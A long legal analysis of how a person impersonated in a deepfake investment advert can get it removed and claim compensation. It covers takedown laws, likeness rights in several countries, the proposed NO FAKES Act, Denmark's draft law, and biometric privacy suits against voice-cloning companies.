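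In India, the February 2026 amendments to the IT Rules cut the time platforms have to obey a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. The deadline for acting on an individual's complaint about intimate images or electronic impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", fell from 24 hours to two. A fake investment advert showing a real adviser is electronic impersonation, so an Indian adviser could use this complaint route without going to court. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its protection from liability for users' content.

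For a larger campaign, the person shown can seek a John Doe order against the unknown fraudsters, as Ankur Warikoo did, and sue the platforms and any known sellers by name. A judge can grant an interim order without hearing the fraudsters if the claimant shows an apparently sound case, harm that money could not repair, and a greater risk from refusing the order than from granting it. The order lists the links to remove and often lets the claimant send the platforms new links to similar material without starting another case. A platform that disagrees can ask the court to decide. This works well against re-uploads, but someone still has to find each link.

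The US TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover the adviser's advert. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' content to remove non-consensual intimate images, including realistic fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The images must show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, but the adviser appears fully clothed, talking about investments. The Act also does not cover a cloned voice alone, because it applies only to visual material.

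She has a better chance with a copyright notice if she or her firm owns the webinar footage. The US copyright statute protects a host from damages for users' infringements only if it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, after which the host normally restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A fraudster will rarely send one because it requires a name, an address and a statement under penalty of perjury. The claim depends on the copied picture, because newly generated speech in her voice does not reproduce the original sound recording. The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas, would provide a removal procedure that does not depend on copyright.

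Singapore relies more on its police and government. Under its Online Criminal Harms Act, the authorities can direct a platform to block an account or disable content when they suspect it is part of a scam. They can do this while the scam is still being prepared, before anyone loses money. The person shown in an advert cannot issue a direction and has to report the advert to the police.

The Act also allows orders about a platform's systems. In September 2025 the police directed Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonate government office holders. The required measures included stronger facial recognition and faster review of reports from Singapore. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. An ordinary adviser would benefit only if Meta extended those measures beyond officials.

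### Speed, copies and satire

Platforms do not seem to publish how often impersonation adverts return after removal. A simple model can still show why re-uploads matter as much as speed. Suppose that one copy of the fake is online at a time, each copy lasts r days, and the fraudster needs g days to replace it. The fake is then online for this share of the time:

r / (r + g).

If the fraudster reposts the fake one day after each removal, and each removal takes 19 days, the fake is online 95% of the time. Nineteen days was the shortest delay after the lawyers' email in the Munich case. Removal after 48 hours reduces the share to 67%, and removal after three hours to 11%. But if the platform blocks simple copies, and the fraudster then needs ten days (an invented figure) to get a new version through, removal after 48 hours leaves the fake online only 17% of the time. Blocking copies could therefore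 achieve almost as much as a three-hour deadline while giving reviewers two days to decide.

They need that time because similar videos can have opposite meanings. A comedian may use a politician's face to mock them, and a journalist may show a fake advert to warn people about it. The Frankfurt definition allows for this, since a caption reading "this is a scam" changes the meaning, but matching software may detect only that the picture is the same. The Munich court also recognised that satire, art and pages that openly comment on someone can be lawful.

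A wrongful removal can last much longer than a deepfake advert. In March 2024 a Warsaw court ordered Meta to restore the pages of a Polish drug-policy group. Meta appealed, and a year later the pages were still offline, according to EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025). The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to challenge it, but a campaign group may need its page back within days.

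The rule for paid adverts should be stricter than the rule for ordinary posts. A platform already reviews an advert before publishing it, and can pause one while it asks the advertiser to prove that the person shown agreed. The pause delays a genuine advertiser by a day or two, and the advertiser can get its money back. Satire rarely needs a paid advert that links to an investment group. For ordinary posts, the platform should have longer to decide and should let the uploader explain any post whose meaning is unclear.

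## Claims based on a right in one's own likeness

Taking the advert down does not compensate the adviser. To claim money, she needs a legal right that the fraudster infringed. She can also cite that right to a platform or a judge to explain why the advert is illegal. A right in her own likeness fits best because she does not have to prove that the advert damaged her reputation.

The right of publicity in US states mainly covers advertising, and only some states extend it to other uses. German and Chinese law protect a person's likeness whether or not anyone makes money from the copy. English law has no likeness right, while Indian courts have developed one case by case.

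All these laws apply only if the audience can recognise the person. They therefore protect the person shown, but seldom help a performer whose face the software has replaced.

| Law | Who is protected, and does voice count? | Must the use be commercial? | Who can be liable besides the fraudster? | Main remedies | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 3344 | Anyone; actual voice only | Yes | Sellers who knowingly use the likeness | $750 or actual loss, if greater; profits; injunction | 70 years, if the identity had commercial value |
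| New York Civil Rights Law 50 and 51 | Anyone; voice counts | Yes | Businesses that use the likeness in the state | Injunction; damages, with more for knowing use | 40 years, for residents whose identity had commercial value |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Anyone; imitations of a voice count | Not for knowing publication | Distributors; providers of tools made mainly for unauthorised copies | Actual loss; profits; injunction | 10 years, then while commercial use continues |
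| Illinois Right of Publicity Act | Anyone; digital copies of a voice count | Not for knowing distribution of a digital replica | People who knowingly help to distribute it | $1,000 or actual loss and profits, if greater | 50 years |
| Germany | Anyone; voice counts | No | Publishers; hosts that ignore a clear notice | Injunction; notional licence fee; compensation for serious harm | 10 years for pictures and commercial interests |
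| United Kingdom | People with a trading reputation; voice largely untested | In practice, yes | Businesses behind the false endorsement | Injunction; damages or profits | Goodwill can pass to the estate |
| China | Anyone; voice counts | No | Makers and users of the copy; platforms that ignore a notice | Apology; damages; injunction | Close relatives can sue |
| India | Mainly well-known people; voice counts | Usually | Sellers, websites and tool providers | Interim injunction | Delhi High Court has refused protection |

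### Is a cloned voice the person's own voice?

The adviser's face raises few legal difficulties because the advert uses real footage of her. A claim over a fraudulent phone call in her cloned voice would be harder, especially in California.

Section 3344 covers the knowing use of a person's "voice" to advertise or sell something. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency had hired a backing singer to imitate Bette Midler after Midler refused to appear in a car advert. The federal appeals court held that the statute protected only Midler's actual voice, but it let her sue under judge-made law because the agency had deliberately imitated the distinctive voice of a widely known singer. It is unclear whether a cloned voice counts as the person's actual voice or an imitation, because software makes it from real recordings of the person but the output is not itself a recording of them.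 If the courts treat a clone as an imitation, an ordinary adviser would lose under the statute and would not be famous enough to bring the judge-made claim.

New York's statute also expressly covers a person's voice. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal court there let two actors pursue claims under the statute over AI copies of their voices. Claimants have only one year to sue.

Two other states, Tennessee and Illinois, have removed the doubt. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as any sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, including a simulation. An amendment to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act, in force since January 2025, covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies that a reasonable person would take for the real individual. Both laws apply to people who knowingly publish a fake, even if they sell nothing. That could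 help in a claim over a fraudulent call that used a cloned voice, although a call to one person may not count as making the fake available to the public.

In August 2025 the Berlin Regional Court reached a similar result without a special statute, ruling for Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German. A YouTuber had used an AI voice resembling Lehmann's in two videos that mocked the government and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The court held that a person's general personality right covers their voice, whether a human impressionist or a machine imitates it. It rejected the defence of satire because the videos were not about Lehmann and only used the familiar voice to attract viewers, some of whom might think he had agreed to speak the words.

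Lehmann received a notional licence fee of €4,000, or €2,000 for each video, plus the cost of the lawyer's warning letter. The fee is the price that reasonable parties would have agreed for the use. The claim rests on unjust enrichment, so the claimant need not prove fault or a financial loss. German courts also do not ask whether the person would ever have agreed, which matters to the adviser because she would never have licensed her face to a fraudster.

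China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids forging someone's portrait with information technology and extends the rules on portraits to voices. The Beijing Internet Court applied the code to an AI voice in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company passed them to a software firm, which built a text-to-speech product from them. Yin later heard the synthetic voice in online videos.

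The court asked whether the public, or people in the relevant field, could link the synthetic voice to Yin by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation, and found that they could. It also held that owning the copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. The media company and the software firm had to pay 250,000 yuan. Two resellers and the operator of the app paid no damages because they were not at fault, though the operator had to apologise. In China, a careful business that buys a voice from an apparently legitimate supplier may therefore owe the recorded person very little.

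### False endorsement in England, interim orders in India

In English law the adviser would have to sue for passing off, a claim that traders use against rivals who pretend to be them. She would need to prove that she has goodwill among customers in the country, that the advert falsely suggested her endorsement, and that this damaged her goodwill. In *Irvine v Talksport*, a radio station altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine so that he seemed to be listening to it. The Court of Appeal raised the damages from £2,000 to £25,000 in 2003, because Irvine would not have endorsed anything for less. A well-known British broadcaster could use this precedent against a fake advert, but the German adviser probably could not, because she has no clients in England.

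Indian courts draw on the constitutional right to privacy, trade mark law, passing off and performers' rights. Their orders can cover more of the parties behind a fake than most courts' orders do. In 2024 the singer Arijit Singh obtained an interim order from the Bombay High Court against several defendants, some of whom offered tools that turned any voice into a copy of his. Most successful claimants are film stars, singers or sports stars whose endorsement has an obvious price. A lesser-known adviser has an arguable claim because everyone has a right to privacy, but the case law on commercial value would help her less.

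In India, these claims are mainly a way to get fakes removed. Few reach a final award. The claimant gets an interim injunction, the links disappear, and the parties settle or stop litigating. In 2010 the Delhi High Court awarded the singer Daler Mehndi only 100,000 rupees over dolls that imitated him.

### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no federal likeness right that covers deepfakes in general. Members of Congress have tried to create one four times in about three years, including a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The latest attempt, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it, with a substitute text, on 18 June.

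The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute that Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn proposed, would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The definition covers recordings in which the person never appeared, and real recordings whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. The adviser's advert would probably qualify in both ways, because it used a wholly synthetic voice and turned a real webinar into an investment pitch.

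The right would be property, but nobody could buy it outright from a living person or seize it in bankruptcy. A licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it could last at most ten years, or five for a child. Union agreements could set different terms. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the likeness publicly could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after death.

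**Who would be liable.** The bill targets people who make a replica available to the public. It would not penalise someone who only generates one, so an editor who hands the file to a fraudster might escape liability. Tool providers would be liable only if their product is mainly designed or promoted for copying specifically identified people without permission, or has little other commercial use. The adviser could therefore sue the maker of an app advertised as a clone of her voice, but not the voice-cloning company in the invented case merely because a customer misused its general tool. On this point, the bill is narrower than the order Singh obtained.

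Under the bill, a social network would be liable only if it had received a valid notice or court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, which does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims.

**How a notice would work.** The person shown would identify the fake and its location, and state in good faith that nobody authorised it and that no exception applies. The platform would then have to:

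- remove the fake as soon as is technologically and practically feasible;
- remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint;
- tell both the person who complained and the uploader.

The uploader could send a counter-notice. The platform could restore the material after waiting at least 14 days, unless the person shown in it sued.

The duty to find copies is weaker than it sounds. The platform may choose the fingerprinting method, and the definition allows a cryptographic hash, which a fraudster could defeat by re-saving the advert at lower quality. The Frankfurt ruling for Eckart von Hirschhausen requires Meta to search much more widely.

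The bill would also help victims identify the uploader by having a court clerk issue a subpoena if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first weighing the evidence as under *Dendrite*. But the subpoena applies only to an "online service", which for most tools means a company that has chosen to register an agent with the Copyright Office. A voice-cloning company could apparently avoid this procedure by not registering, and the adviser would then need an ordinary subpoena.

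**What a defendant would pay.** The claimant could recover actual damages plus profits, or the following fixed amounts if they were greater:

| Defendant | Fixed amount |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

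A platform of the last type would reach the cap after 150 displays, which a paid advert can exceed within minutes. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful conduct and would have to award a successful claimant reasonable lawyers' fees. The adviser could not claim under the bill for the present advert, because the bill covers only conduct after its enactment.

#### Exceptions and free-speech objections

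The exceptions cover genuine news, documentaries, satire, criticism and fleeting uses. A documentary loses its exception if it falsely suggests that the person took part. A label such as "made with AI" would not be a defence.

Civil-liberties groups have opposed the bill for years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, objected that the 2025 version would push platforms towards filters that cannot recognise parody, make it easy to unmask critics, and expose the makers of lawful tools to lawsuits. The sponsors answered part of this criticism. Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* explains that the revised bill adds the counter-notice and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions.

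The counter-notice is a poor remedy for an anonymous satirist. It requires a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary, contact details such as a home address, and consent to a lawsuit in a US court. The platform must send a copy to the person who complained before restoring the video, and may still leave the video offline.

Platforms also have a financial reason to remove videos. If a platform thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will reject a satire defense, keeping the video up after a notice carries an expected cost of $2,500 (10% of $25,000) before legal fees, and few posts earn that much. A platform that reasonably believes a video is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. This relief would matter most to a platform that reasonably believes a realistic video is satire, but the text does not extend it to that case.

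Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. This penalty deters dishonest complaints, but it is odd that someone who sends such a notice could owe five times as much as an individual who posts a fake. The bill would strike a better balance, without protecting fraudsters who sell investments, if it extended the reasonable-belief protection to satire and required a judge to approve the unmasking of anyone who plausibly claims to be a satirist.

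#### Where the bill stands

Some senators raised similar concerns in committee and agreed to work on them with the sponsors before the floor vote, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). In June the House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up the companion bill.

Blackburn has since tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, alone blocked it on 30 September. It was reportedly blocked again in November. One senator can stop a bill in this way only when its supporters try to pass it by unanimous consent. Senate leaders could still schedule a normal debate and vote, but the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

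If it does pass, Donaldson notes, claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 would survive, including those under the ELVIS Act. The Illinois amendment took effect one day before that date.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark proposes adding a likeness right to its Copyright Act. A broad group of political parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the government notified a draft to the European Commission. Section 73a of the draft would require a person's consent before anyone could make available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of that person's "personal physical characteristics", such as appearance or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after the year of the person's death. Section 65a would protect performers against realistic imitations of their performances.

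Section 73a would cover the adviser's advert if it reached the public in Denmark. She would not have to be Danish, because *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* extends the section to all natural persons. She also would not have to be well known or prove a commercial purpose. Like the US bill, the section applies to sharing the imitation but not to making it.

**The satire exception.** Section 73a does not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The explanatory notes list life, health, private life, reputation and property. A fraudster therefore could not rely on the exception by labelling an investment advert "satire", because the advert endangers viewers' property.

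Political videos will be harder to judge. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, told the news agency Ritzau in an interview carried by B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), that someone had turned a photo from her own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it a serious intrusion, even if it carried a satire label. She expects the line to be difficult to draw and wants the courts to draw it, but platforms have to decide long before any court does.

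According to the notes to the Danish draft, the new rules are intended primarily to trigger platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act. The remedies reflect this by focusing more on removal than on money. The draft lets a court order the removal of an imitation that breaches section 73a, but leaves the section out of the Copyright Act's list of offences. It extends the Act's rule on payment and damages to section 65a, which covers performers, but not to section 73a. An ordinary person shown in a fake would therefore have to claim money under Denmark's general law of damages. Anyone planning a claim would need to check whether the October bill keeps this difference.

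*Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) presents the Danish plan as a copyright-based removal tool for individuals. The European Parliament's research service describes the approach as novel, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). Critics object that copyright protects works people create, and people don't create their own faces. Copyright can also be sold, which fits poorly with a right meant to protect dignity. One advantage of using copyright is that platforms have handled copyright complaints for decades and tend to act on them quickly.

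The copyright label probably matters less than either side suggests. The Digital Services Act covers anything that is illegal under EU or national law, so a breach of Germany's image right already supports a formal notice. A short rule with no test of harm or commercial purpose makes a reviewer's job easier, but Denmark could have put that rule in any statute. Fraudulent adverts were already unlawful in Denmark. According to the notes to the draft, using a person's picture in marketing without consent already breaches good marketing practice, and identity theft is already a crime. The new section would add the most protection for people copied outside advertising and for anyone whose voice alone is used.

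The European Commission commented on Denmark's draft on 3 February 2026. Denmark must take the comments into account as far as possible, but they do not delay adoption as a "detailed opinion" under EU law would. They neither block the draft nor confirm that it complies with EU law.

The draft was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would apply from the new year. The bill was still before parliament in late October. Olson refers to a "new deepfake regime" in an article of 7 December, but that doesn't show that parliament has voted, so anyone relying on section 73a would need to check the parliamentary record first.

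Cyprus's parliament moved faster, adding a similar right against deepfakes to the country's copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. France and Italy have chosen criminal provisions instead.

### How much the adviser might receive

The adviser's strongest claim is in Germany. The 1907 statute on pictures, the KUG, forbids distributing her picture without her consent, and her general personality right covers her voice. German conflict rules let her choose German law because the harm occurred there. In California she could base her claim on her face and avoid the dispute about cloned voices. Tennessee and Illinois law would matter only if the advert also reached people in those states. A claim in China would gain her little, since Chinese courts apply the law of the victim's home to online violations of personality rights, which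 in her case is German law.

The table compares amounts at round exchange rates of €1 to $1.15, £0.87, 8 yuan or 100 rupees, without adjusting for inflation.

| Award or fixed sum | Original amount | Approximate euros |
|---|---|---|
| California, statutory minimum | $750 | €650 |
| Illinois, statutory minimum | $1,000 | €870 |
| India, Daler Mehndi dolls (2010) | 100,000 rupees | €1,000 |
| NO FAKES bill, individual defendant | $5,000 per work | €4,300 |
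| Germany, Lehmann's voice (2025) | €4,000 for two videos | €4,000 |
| Germany, the presenter Günther Jauch's picture used as clickbait (2021) | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| NO FAKES bill, platform that tried to comply | $25,000 per work | €22,000 |
| England, Irvine's false endorsement (2003) | £25,000 | €29,000 |
| China, Yin's voice (2024) | 250,000 yuan | €31,000 |
| California, Midler's voice (jury award after the appeal) | $400,000 | €350,000 |
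| NO FAKES bill, cap for a platform that did not try | $750,000 per work | €650,000 |

Most of the larger awards went to people who could charge a high price for an endorsement, which an adviser with a local practice cannot do. A notional fee between €2,000 and €10,000 seems realistic for her in Germany. The whole advert relied on her face and voice, which justifies more than Lehmann received for each video, but she is far less famous than Jauch. If she could prove that clients left because of the advert, she could claim the lost income from a defendant who was at fault, but she could not simply add the notional fee for the same loss.

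California's $750 minimum award does not increase with the number of adverts. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company used an expert's name on 14,060 certificates without permission. At $750 per certificate, the award would have been about $10.5 million, but the court allowed $750 in total because the uses formed a single claim.

The Californian statute also lets her claim the profits from the use of her likeness. If viewers had deposited $300,000, those profits could in theory be much more than a licence fee. But a court would have to decide how much of the money viewers deposited because of her face and how much because of the promised returns. The viewers also have a better claim to the money than she does, since it was theirs.

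### A strong claim with nobody to pay it

Tracing the fraudster costs money before any court awards her a cent. Suppose the adviser would win €8,000. Take the invented 22% chance, from the earlier calculation, that the advertising records or a mark in the file lead to a real person, and add a 30% chance that this person has money within reach of a court. The claim is then worth

€8,000 × 0.22 × 0.30 = €528.

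If the orders to identify the fraudster cost €5,000, she should expect to lose about €4,500. To break even, she would need an award of about €76,000 (€5,000 divided by 0.066). In the table, only Midler's award and the cap in the unpassed US bill exceed that.

If a statute doubled the damages, the value of her claim would rise to €1,056, still far below the cost. Lower tracing costs would help more. If a criminal investigation identified the fraudster and her lawyer could read the file for a few hundred euros, the same €8,000 claim might be worth bringing. Several people shown in the same group's adverts could also share the cost of one disclosure order.

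A German claimant generally cannot sue an unknown fraudster in Germany, because she has to name the defendant and give an address where the court can deliver the papers. American, English and Indian courts accept claims against unnamed people. A judgment against someone who never appears in court may help her get copies removed, but it will not cover her legal fees.

The adviser should therefore use her likeness right mainly to support notices and an injunction. The right's clarity saves time there, and she does not need the fraudster's name. She should seek damages first from a defendant with an address and assets. In a case like David Taylor-Robinson's, that might be a supplement seller, if the doctor could prove that the seller commissioned the fake or knowingly used it to sell its products. The adviser's fraudster sold only places in a chat group, so she has no such company to sue.

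## Claims based on biometric privacy and data protection

The adviser may never find the fraudster, but the voice-cloning company has an address and paying customers. Laws on biometric privacy and data protection could make the company liable because they govern what it does with a person's recording, even if someone else publishes the result. Many of these claims depend on whether copying a face or voice legally counts as creating biometric data or only as handling a picture or sound.

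### When a recording becomes a measurement

Much of the software used to make fakes measures a person's face or voice, although a webinar recording is not itself such a measurement. A face-swapping program converts a photo into a list of numbers that describes the face. Many voice-cloning programs convert a recording into a speaker embedding, a similar list that describes the voice, and generate new speech from it. Speaker-recognition software compares such embeddings to check whether two recordings come from the same person.

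Other cloning programs feed the recording into the model as an example to continue, without creating a separate embedding, so their makers have a stronger argument that they never created a voiceprint. Lip-syncing software may measure even less, because it has to locate the mouth and jaw but does not have to determine what distinguishes one person from another.

| Law | What counts as biometric | Ordinary photos and recordings | Who can enforce it | Money for the person shown |
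|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry" | Photographs excluded | The person | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual loss if greater |
| Texas | Almost the same list | Not on the list | Attorney General | None; the state can collect up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington, 2017 law | Automatic measurements that someone uses to identify a specific individual | Excluded, along with data generated from them | Attorney General | None |
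| Washington, 2023 health-data law | Includes face images and voice recordings that could yield an identifying template | Can be covered | The person; Attorney General | Actual loss, which a court can increase |
| EU and UK: GDPR | Results of "specific technical processing" that allow or confirm unique identification | Personal data, but not automatically biometric | The person; regulators | Financial loss and non-material harm |
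| China | Biometric identification information | Personal information | The person; regulators | Based on the loss or the company's gain |
| India, 2023 Act | No separate category | Covered in digital form, unless the person made them public | Data Protection Board | None |

### Consent and damages in Illinois

The most important US biometric privacy law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, because individuals can enforce it themselves. Before obtaining someone's voiceprint or face scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a deletion schedule and protect the data with reasonable care. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and may disclose them only with consent or in a few listed cases.

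The release must come from the person whose voice it is or their authorised representative, so a voice-cloning company gains little from having its customer tick a box to confirm they have permission. An actor who signed a release would have to check the terms of the licence before bringing a claim.

A successful claimant recovers $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is greater. The court can add lawyers' fees and an injunction. Since August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method has been liable for only one violation. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

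In April 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois applied the new limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). One claimant, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. At $5,000 each, they would have been worth $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, but his claim for collection is now worth one award.

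The exclusion of photographs gives companies limited protection. Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from pictures on the internet, argued that the exclusion covered its work. A federal court disagreed, distinguishing a photograph from the face geometry that software extracts from it, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*. The adviser could draw the same distinction between a sound recording and a voiceprint.

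### Could the company have identified her?

Courts have mostly required that the data be capable of identifying someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because the "face signatures" that Facebook made from uploaded photos could not identify people who did not use Facebook. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's answer to the point that the software could predict gender: knowing someone's gender narrows the search to about half the population, and the software had got Zellmer's gender wrong.

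Trial judges have rejected several claims for similar reasons:

- X used software that turns each picture into a hash to find nudity. The claimant did not show that the hashes identified anyone in the pictures, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*.
- Estée Lauder's virtual make-up tool scanned faces, but the claimants did not allege that they had given names or email addresses that could connect the scans to them, as The Fashion Law reports.
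- A photo-sharing service at Northwestern University events won in April 2026 because the claimant had not adequately alleged that it collected biometric data at all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026).

A Facebook user got further in Delgado v. Meta, which concerns voice messages. Meta argued that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in a May 2026 decision. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that the decision was unsealed in June. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, Illston wrote that "BIPA applies if it could", meaning if Meta could identify the user from her voice data. There was evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. Illston declined to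 say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

These decisions are more consistent than they appear, because Delgado had an account with Meta, while Zellmer had no account that the face signature could be linked to. The adviser's position is closer to Zellmer's, because the account at the voice-cloning company belongs to the fraudster. Her lawyer would need something else connecting the sample to her, such as a file name or a script that begins with her name.

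Her case would be easier if the company checked for consent by comparing the uploaded voice with a live recording of the customer, because that comparison needs voiceprints or something very close to them. A careful company may therefore face a stronger claim under BIPA than one that clones whatever it receives. Illinois could remove this incentive to skip the check with a narrow exemption for consent checks that delete the measurements immediately.

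### Rulings on filters and avatars

No court seems to have decided whether a face-swapping program creates a scan of face geometry under BIPA. The closest ruling is Hartman v. Meta, about Messenger filters that add effects such as bunny ears. The software has to calculate where the parts of the face are, and the court let the claim continue, according to *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. A face swap calculates more than a filter, since it has to copy what makes the face recognisable. But the court was only ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true.

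The suit over Lensa, an app that turns selfies into avatars, failed for lack of evidence about the training data. Tyrone Brantley argued that a huge public collection of pictures was "virtually certain" to include images of him. Inside Class Actions' *Judge makes class action claims against Magic Avatar AI app disappear* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the case because he lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction over the company. The adviser would have a more specific allegation if a content credential or the company's logs showed that a customer had uploaded ten minutes of her speech.

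### The voiceprint suits of 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer cases concern the recordings that companies used to train their models. Musicians began by suing the makers of music generators, and Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) alleges that Suno took voiceprints from their performances. In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators brought separate class actions against nine companies. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists them as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung.

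ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows 12 cases pending on 28 May, including three against the meeting-transcription service Fireflies.AI. The claims have since spread beyond AI developers. In August, customers accused Walmart of illegally collecting their voiceprints (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*).

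For people whose voices fraudsters clone, the most relevant suit is the one against ElevenLabs. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company extracted speakers' voiceprints and that these are now embedded in its models' parameters, where they cannot be deleted on request. It cites a privacy notice in which ElevenLabs describes analysing speech "to formulate a distinct voice model". The claimants want the court to order the company to destroy the models or retrain them without the data. An earlier case, in which two voice actors alleged that ElevenLabs had built default voices from their audiobooks, ended in a confidential settlement in August 2025 without a ruling on these issues.

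Google (2026) sets out the main defence in its motion to dismiss a musicians' suit, Kogon v. Google. BIPA does not define "voiceprint", and Google argues that the word means a record that can identify a particular speaker. Google says the musicians' own account is that the training process anonymised the recordings, cut them up and mixed them together. It also argues that the musicians licensed their recordings to YouTube, and that federal copyright law overrides a state claim that would withdraw that permission. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports that Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, sees an advantage for claimants in BIPA's separation from copyright, because a BIPA claim might avoid the defence of fair use. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google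 and Meta have also asked judges to dismiss the narrators' suits.

Google's argument about identification is much stronger for training than for cloning. A general model may learn from thousands of voices without keeping a usable measurement of any one singer's voice, but a cloning tool has to capture what is distinctive about one chosen person, because that is what the customer pays for. Google's own motion quotes the privacy notice of its ProducerAI service, under which the models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from vocals that users upload. The adviser's complaint would concern such an upload.

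### Where the conduct happened

BIPA does not apply to conduct that took place mainly outside Illinois. In McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Illinois residents had phoned a financial company that used voiceprints to verify callers. Amazon processed the calls in Virginia, its supplier Pindrop did the authentication in Georgia, and the financial company operated from Massachusetts. A federal appeals court ruled for Amazon in May 2026 because too little had happened in Illinois, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026). Pindrop won because BIPA exempts financial institutions, and the court held that the exemption covers a firm that authenticates their customers.

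The narrators suing ElevenLabs are trying to avoid Amazon's defence. Their complaint alleges that they made the recordings in Illinois, that their public profiles showed where they worked, and that the company sells cloned speech to customers in that state. Clearview's location argument failed at the first stage because the court wanted more facts, so a tool provider with its servers and staff outside Illinois may still win once the court has the evidence.

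The state also matters. In September 2026, Meta defeated a Californian's voiceprint suit because the judge found that the man had authorised the use of his voice data, while the Illinois-law case against it continued (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). The adviser never accepted the voice-cloning company's terms, so a defence of authorisation should not work against her.

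### Texas and Washington

Texas's statute requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose, but only the Attorney General can sue. A suit by the state can cost a company far more than a private claim, but it doesn't compensate individual victims for their losses. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026).

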